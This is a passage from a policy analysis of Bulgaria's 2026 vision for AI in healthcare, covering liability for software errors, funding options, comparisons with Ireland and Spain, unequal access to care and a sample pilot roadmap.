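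However, a court can't order anyone to disclose logs that no longer exist. Hospitals must keep logs for only six months, so this one could lawfully have deleted them eight months before the woman learned of her cancer. The AI Act lets national law require longer storage, and Bulgaria should use this to make hospitals keep the tool's output and version number for as long as they keep the image. This would cost very little.

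| | Doctor | Hospital | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must prove | Bad practice, harm, and a link between them | The same for its staff, or a failing of its own | A defect, harm, and a link between them |
| Must there be fault? | Yes, but the law presumes it | Yes, on the part of its staff | No |
| Likely defence | A competent colleague would also have missed it | Staff followed the instructions and were trained | The tool performed as stated |
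| Most useful evidence | Blind readings by other radiologists | Training records, complaints and logs | Error rates from many patients |

The producer may also argue that the radiologist made the final decision. Under Article 13 of the directive, this doesn't reduce what the producer owes the patient if a defect contributed to the harm. The patient could claim the full sum from either the producer or the hospital if she proves her case against that party, and the two could then dispute how to split the payment. The hospital's purchase contract may settle that dispute in the seller's favour, so the hospital's lawyer should read it before the radiologists start using the tool.

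The producer has a better defence on causation, because it can argue that the radiologist might have dismissed a correct warning. This is plausible, because doctors in the skin-disease study by Chanda and colleagues rejected about a third of the correct answers that would have fixed their own mistakes.

### Should clinicians carry most of the responsibility?

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health places responsibility for the use and results of AI platforms on "the team and organisation" that use them, and professional responsibility on the health professionals. It doesn't mention the producer here.

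Taken literally, responsibility for results would make the hospital pay even if its doctors had done everything right, which goes further than current law. The ministry probably didn't mean that. If it meant that the producer is not responsible, Bulgaria couldn't put this into law, because Article 15 of the directive forbids national rules that exclude a producer's liability to an injured person. The word "team" is also a poor choice, because the woman can't sue a team, and one can include a radiologist, a technician and an IT manager.

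There are good reasons to keep doctors responsible for their own decisions. A radiologist, unlike the software company, can order a CT scan, ask about weight loss or notice that the image is blurred. Personal responsibility may also make her look more carefully. Doctors already answer for how they use laboratory results, though they don't make the equipment. Patients also need someone nearby to complain to, not just a company in another country.

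But responsibility only improves safety if the responsible person can prevent the error. If a program tends to miss tumours behind the heart and 50 hospitals use it, each hospital might see one such case a year and regard it as bad luck. The producer could collect all 50 cases, find the pattern and fix the program for everyone, but it has less reason to do so if doctors and their insurers pay for every miss.

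Heavy personal liability can also distort a doctor's judgement. If a radiologist dismisses a spot that the tool has marked, the log will show that she overruled it. She may order a scan she considers unnecessary because she would find it hard to defend herself in court if she turned out to be wrong. She would then in effect be following the program, even though the liability rule was meant to protect her independence.

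On balance, doctors shouldn't bear most of the responsibility for software errors. A better clause would make the radiologist responsible for reading the image with ordinary care, the hospital for choosing, monitoring and updating the tool and training its staff, and the producer for the tool's performance and for what it discloses about the tool's limits. If more than one of them contributed to the harm, the patient should be able to recover the full sum from any of those who did, and they should divide the cost among themselves.

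Even this wouldn't help the woman if the shadow was so faint that most good radiologists would have missed it and the tool worked as well as its maker promised. Nobody would be at fault, and the product wouldn't be defective. Sweden compensates many avoidable injuries through patient insurance without requiring proof of negligence. A similar Bulgarian scheme could also cover injuries unrelated to AI, which would be fairer than giving a patient better protection just because her doctor used AI.

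## Who would pay, who would carry it out and who would benefit

Rules on safety and liability help patients only if hospitals have the AI software. Introducing it requires money, an organisation to do the work and a minister who wants it done. Bulgaria had three health ministers in 2026, and only the first, Silvi Kirilov, clearly backed the vision.

### After February 2026

Mihail Okoliyski, the caretaker minister, presented his team's results on 7 May. BTA's *Health Ministry Team Reports Back* (2026) lists free flu vaccines for children under 7, wider screening of newborns for rare diseases, home visits to young families and contracts for 100 new dispensaries in small and remote settlements. The only digital item is an upgrade of the eHealth app. BTA's summary doesn't mention the vision, but that is weak evidence of what Okoliyski thought of it, because a team with less than three months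 in office would naturally report what it had finished.

Katya Ivkova became health minister in Rumen Radev's government, which took over after the April election. In July she said the National Health Map, which sets out the country's healthcare needs, dated from 2018 and should become a digital tool that tracks those needs in real time (BTA, *National Health Map Needs Update and Digitalization, Minister Ivkova Says*, 2026). In October she announced a system for assessing care quality as part of an upgraded NHIS (Duma, 20 October 2026).

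By early December 2026, there seemed to be no news that the ministry had adopted, revised or withdrawn the vision, or written a roadmap for it. Ivkova may still be pursuing the vision, since a ministry can work on a roadmap for months without announcing it.

Ivkova's two projects don't need AI, but they might help AI in healthcare more than the vision has. An up-to-date map would show which districts most need help with reading scans. A quality system could supply the missing figures on complications and deaths. Ivkova said the results would not affect hospitals' funding for now, which may encourage them to report complications honestly.

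### Where the money could come from

The proposed fund would draw on the state budget, EU programmes and private partners. The Bulgarian Ministry of Health would use the state budget especially for systems with a provable return on investment. The first pilots would probably have to rely on the other two sources, because it usually takes a pilot to prove a return.

The state could afford a small fund. The OECD reports that the public insurer's budget for 2025 was €4.7 billion, 16% more than in 2024. Just 1% of that increase of about €650 million would be €6.5 million, probably enough for several pilots. Kristian Vigenin's proposal to reserve part of each yearly increase is therefore realistic in scale. But Bulgaria bases its health budget largely on past spending, which puts new kinds of spending at a disadvantage. The timing was also bad in 2026, because parliament adopted the framework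 of that year's state budget only on 24 July.

AI would also have to compete for funding with more basic needs. Bulgaria spent 7.9% of its national income on health in 2023, against an OECD average of 9.3%. Hospital care takes 44% of the insurer's spending on services and goods, and medicines and devices take another 27%. Primary care and specialist care outside hospitals get slightly over 7% each. Nurses want better pay. The state planned to screen for cancer, heart disease and diabetes under its national programme against chronic diseases, but it carried out only a small part of the programme for lack of money, according to the OECD's *Access and quality of Bulgaria’s healthcare system*.

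The EU programmes the ministry names (EU4Health, Digital Europe and Horizon Europe) run only until the end of 2027, three years before the vision's end date. Projects that win a grant by then can continue, and successor programmes may follow. But hospitals have to compete for these grants with applicants from across Europe, and a grant normally ends with the project. A hospital might get money to test an AI tool but have none to pay for the licence in the fifth year.

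The vision doesn't mention EU regional funds, but they may be a better source of money, because each country has its own allocation. Bulgaria has already used them to upgrade buildings and equipment for emergency care, and Spain counts on them to fund AI in its health service.

Private partners could supply software and engineers for a pilot, and would expect data, publicity or later sales in return. A free pilot can become expensive if the company sets the price only after staff have got used to the program. Before the pilot starts, the hospital should agree on the price of continued use and secure the right to publish bad results. Okoliyski's team said it had ended dubious public contracts that lacked clarity, and a contract for "AI solutions" with no stated task could easily have the same problem.

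| Source | What it could reasonably pay for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State budget or public insurer | Licences, connection to hospital systems, yearly checks | Competes with staff pay, medicines and screening |
| EU research and health programmes | Pilots and trials | Ends with the project |
| EU regional funds | Equipment and shared infrastructure | Not in the vision |
| Private partners | Software and engineers for a pilot | Wants data or later sales |

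The insurer, the NHIF, already assesses whether medical devices are worth their cost. It could extend this work to AI, which would be quicker than giving the job to a new fund. Either body would need people who understand machine learning.

### Ireland's strategy

Ireland launched a national strategy, *AI for Care*, on 11 March 2026, less than a month after Bulgaria's health ministry published the vision. The Irish Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy* lists similar promises, including faster diagnosis, less paperwork, better screening and mandatory human oversight. The department also promises that AI scribes will cut documentation time by up to 40%, about four times the saving that the large American study found.

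The main difference is that Ireland had an organisation ready to do the work. The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, and its AI and Automation Centre of Excellence sets the rules for using AI tools, according to HSE's *AI and Automation Centre of Excellence (CoE)*. Ireland's strategy places its planned uses of AI on a five-year roadmap, according to the law firm Beauchamps, and the HSE was to publish a more detailed implementation framework soon afterwards. Pulse+IT, a digital health news site, reported that implementation would begin with diagnostics, administration and supply chains, the areas with the most proven success, whereas Bulgaria's vision sets no such order of priority.

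In July 2026 the Irish health regulator, HIQA, published the national guidance on AI that the strategy had announced, according to The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns* (2026). HSE's *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare* (2026) lists steps under way, including AI for medical imaging, a national tool to support decisions about strokes, more than 30 innovation projects and staff training. It doesn't say how many hospitals use the systems or whether patients have done better.

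Not all of this is due to the strategy. A week after the launch, health minister Jennifer Carroll MacNeill wrote that several AI projects were already in place, according to Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026). Most of the examples the HSE gives for its centre are software robots that enter data or process referrals, which save time but aren't clinical AI. In breast screening, where the evidence is strongest, the HSE was still only "exploring" AI in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

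The Journal's *‘Potential benefits but great risks’* reports that health unions complained in launch week that a document on AI use had appeared without real engagement with workers' representatives. Bulgaria can still avoid this mistake because the ministry wants to involve professional bodies and hasn't announced any decisions that would exclude them.

Bulgaria's NHIS already handles electronic prescribing and digitised health records. The Government of Ireland aims to have national electronic prescribing by 2028 and digitised health records by 2032. Although Ireland has a better plan, Bulgaria has better national data, which suggests that its lack of progress isn't mainly a technical problem.

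### Spain's strategy

Spain is probably a better model for Bulgaria, because its central ministry doesn't run the hospitals either and has to persuade the regional governments that do to cooperate with the national strategy. The Spanish Ministry of Health's *AI Strategy for the National Health System* provides for a national AI office and one in each region. The national office coordinates methods and measures progress, while the regional offices assess projects, train staff and follow each program until it is retired.

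The ministry first counted the algorithms already in use, whereas the vision contains no such count. Its inventory of July 2025 found 155, of which 81 were commercial, 56 were the health services' own and 18 were unidentified. Nearly two-thirds were for diagnosis. The inventory also found large differences between regions in the technology and in how well officials knew the law.

Spain also plans a national catalogue of algorithms and a quality seal. To get the seal, a program must pass an assessment of its legal compliance, technology, clinical value, security and cost. The seal informs hospitals, but they may buy programs without it. The ministry says it will make the criteria public, and Bulgaria could adapt them for its own validation platform.

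Spain's strategy has a budget of €297 million, or about €6 per inhabitant. At the same rate, Bulgaria would spend nearly €40 million, which is less than 1% of its public insurer's budget for a single year. The comparison is rough because the Spanish sum combines several programmes, some of which began in 2021 and cover data systems as well as AI. The sum also relies partly on an estimate that 45% of €223 million in EU regional funding will go to AI.

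Spain has twelve numerical indicators, each with targets for 2027 and 2030. For example, the ministry wants 50,000 health professionals trained in AI by 2027 and 87,500 by 2030. These targets are much better than none, but the indicators mostly count activity, such as images analysed, conversations with chatbots and processes automated, so Spain could meet all twelve without finding any more treatable cancers. One indicator counts patients who "have benefited" from AI-supported diagnosis or treatment, but it seems to count everyone who receives it as having benefited.

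The 155 algorithms show that Spanish hospitals were adopting AI before the strategy, so they aren't evidence that the strategy works. Its first test will be whether the 2027 targets are met.

| | Bulgaria | Ireland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Not named | HSE | National AI office, with one in each region |
| Milestones | None before 2030 | Five-year roadmap | Targets for 2027 and 2030 |
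| Budget | None | None in the launch announcements | €297 million |
| Where to start | Not chosen | Diagnostics, administration, supply chains | Joint projects such as transcribing consultations |
| Checks on software | National platform, recommended | Guidance from the regulator | Public criteria and a voluntary seal |
| Known use | A few examples, no count | More than 30 projects | 155 algorithms |

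Bulgaria most needs a named leader. The Ministry of Health writes that AI affects the whole state and requires coordination with all state bodies, including those for cybersecurity, education and national security. If the ministry tries to coordinate with all of them before it starts, it may never begin. A small office in the ministry could start with one use of AI and a few willing hospitals, and consult the other bodies when a decision concerns them.

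The Irish health service already has a useful routine for following up on plans. The Department of Health's *Sláintecare Action Plan 2026*, which covers health reform in general, divides the year's actions into quarterly deliverables. A board led by the top officials of the department and the Health Service Executive meets every quarter to review them. With a similar routine, a new Bulgarian minister could see within a day what was late and who was responsible.

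### Who has trouble getting care

Only 1.1% of Bulgarians said in 2024 that they had gone without medical care because of cost, distance or waiting time, against an OECD average of 3.4%. The share was 2.7% among the poorest fifth of households and 0.3% among the richest. These figures leave out needs that people don't know they have. For example, a man who has never had his blood pressure measured would probably report no unmet need.

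The district of Kardzhali has 0.31 GPs per 1,000 people and Pleven has 0.83, according to the OECD. That is about one GP for every 3,200 people in Kardzhali and one for every 1,200 in Pleven. About a million Bulgarians live in remote areas where it is difficult to reach a hospital emergency department. Ambulances also take longer to reach people in small settlements.

| Population of the settlement | Share of people an ambulance can reach within 8 minutes |
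|---|---|
| Over 25,000 | 87% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 73% |
| 4,000 to 10,000 | 61% |
| Under 4,000 | 51% |

Dispatch software could help to choose which patient gets the next ambulance, and would probably be most useful in cities, where several crews are close to several patients. In a village with one ambulance nearby, there is often no choice to make, and the software can't shorten the drive on mountain roads in winter. The national average response time could therefore improve while villages benefit little.

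Money is the other obstacle. According to the OECD, Bulgarian patients paid 36% of all health spending themselves in 2023, down from almost half ten years earlier, compared with an OECD average of 19%. About two-thirds of what they pay goes on medicines, because public money covers only 23% of spending on medicines, compared with 57% across the OECD. An AI program might find a woman's high blood pressure years earlier, but that won't help her if she can't afford the tablets.

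Uninsured people also have to pay for services directly. The OECD estimates that 6% of the population had no insurance in 2023, while Bulgarian sources give 11% to 12%. About one in four Roma is uninsured. Some lack an identity card or proof of residence, so they are likely to be missing from the records that developers use to train AI.

Breast screening shows how access limits what AI can do. In 2019, 36% of Bulgarian women aged 50 to 69 reported having a mammogram in the past two years, compared with an OECD average of 57%. If Bulgaria detected cancer at the Swedish trial's rates (5.0 per 1,000 women screened without AI and 6.4 with it), screening 36% of 1,000 women in this age group would find 1.8 cancers without AI and 2.3 with it. Screening 57% without AI would find 2.9.

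The calculation is crude because Swedish women differ from Bulgarian ones, and some cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. But it suggests that inviting more women would do more than buying software. AI also makes it easier to screen more women because it reduces radiologists' work. In the poorest fifth, 31% of women had had a mammogram in the previous three years, compared with 66% in the richest, and most screening takes place in cities. If attendance stays like this, better-off women in cities will get most of the benefit of AI.

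### What AI could do for a small hospital

If a patient who can't move one arm arrives at a municipal hospital at night, software could move his scan to the front of a remote specialist's queue. Without the software, the scan might wait an hour.

Few Bulgarian hospitals have a stroke unit or offer modern treatment to remove a clot, so many stroke patients need a transfer. A quick answer from the software helps little if the patient then waits two hours for an ambulance. A stroke pilot should therefore include the transport and the receiving hospital as well as the scanner.

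The new dispensaries could also send scans or heart recordings to a district hospital, where software would put the urgent ones first. Specialists from district hospitals already travel to remote places under a pilot called "Doctors in Small and Remote Settlements". Software could help them make better use of each visit by picking out the patients who most need to see a specialist.

There is little evidence on hospitals with few specialists, and the closest study, of sepsis care in Korean secondary hospitals, was inconclusive. A program may help more in such hospitals because there is more to improve, or less because fewer people can act on its warnings. Only a trial in these hospitals could settle this.

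### How AI could widen the gap

Small hospitals are at a disadvantage at every stage. Suppose a program costs €30,000 a year for connection, training and support, plus €1 per scan. A university hospital with 60,000 scans a year would pay €1.50 per scan, while a municipal hospital with 5,000 would pay €7. The small hospital may also have only one technician, who has to connect the program to an old scanner and keep the rest of the network running.

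Checking the software is even harder, and a small hospital sees too few cases to do it properly on its own. If the municipal hospital sees 25 brain haemorrhages a year and the supplier promises that the program will detect 90% of them, the hospital should expect two or three misses. Five misses could mean that the program has become twice as bad as promised, but a program that works as promised would also miss five or more in about one year in ten. Twenty such hospitals together would see 500 haemorrhages a year, enough to make the difference between 50 misses and 100 obvious.

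The ministry's best remedy is shared national platforms with equal access for small municipalities. One contract could spread the fixed cost across many hospitals, and one team could collect errors from all of them. But the hospitals would all depend on the same program, so one bad update could affect every emergency department on the same night. New versions should therefore go to a few hospitals first.

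The ministry also proposes targeted funding for regional and municipal hospitals. Ivkova told journalists in July that EU competition rules don't allow payments for clinical pathways to differ between public and private hospitals. So if the insurer paid more for each scan that AI helped to read, rich private hospitals would also receive the extra money, and probably most of it if they did the most scans. A grant for connecting and checking the software in places with few specialists would reach small hospitals more directly.

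Finally, the ministry wants to monitor digital inequality between districts and compensate those furthest behind. This is a good idea if the ministry measures what patients get. If it only counted licences, a district where every hospital had bought a program would score well even if staff in half the hospitals had switched it off.

None of these remedies deals with what patients pay or with people who have no insurance. Software can't fix either problem, though the ministry could bar hospitals that receive public money for AI from charging patients extra for its use. The ministry could also involve the country's 352 health mediators, who come from the communities they serve, speak Romani, Turkish or other local languages, and accompany people to doctors. If a program flags a patient who has no phone or doesn't read Bulgarian, a mediator may be the only person who can get that patient to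 a doctor.

### What a roadmap would have to state

A roadmap should specify who does what, by when and with whose money, and which results would count as failure. The table shows this for a hypothetical stroke pilot.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and place | Flag brain haemorrhages on CT scans in 20 municipal hospitals |
| Who is responsible | A named official at the ministry and a named doctor in each hospital |
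| Dates | 10 hospitals, chosen by lot, start in January 2028, the others a year later |
| Money | Licences, connection, training and checks for five years, with a payer for each |
| Starting point | Time from scan to a specialist's decision, measured throughout 2027 |
| Success | The median time falls from 60 minutes to 40 or less, compared with hospitals still waiting |
| Safety limit | Pause if the program misses more than 15% of haemorrhages |
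| Failure | End the pilot if the time falls by less than 10 minutes |
| Publication | All results by June 2029, whatever they are |

A fall of 10 to 20 minutes would be neither a success nor a failure, and the roadmap should specify what happens in that case, for example another six months with better training. An institution with no stake in the result, such as a medical university, should do the measuring. The ministry should set the limits before the pilot starts, because it will be tempted to change them once it has spent the money.

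The pilot should also record deaths and disability three months after the stroke, though 20 small hospitals would probably have too few patients to show a clear difference. The time taken to reach a decision is an acceptable main measure because stroke treatment works better when it starts early.

The ministry should publish results separately for small and large hospitals, since a national average can improve while the gap between the two grows. For example, if the time to a decision fell from 40 minutes to 20 in large hospitals and from 80 to 75 in small ones, the average would improve, but the gap would grow from 40 minutes to 55. The roadmap therefore also needs a target for the gap if the aim is equal access. The ministry should also count how many of the patients were uninsured and how many paid extra.
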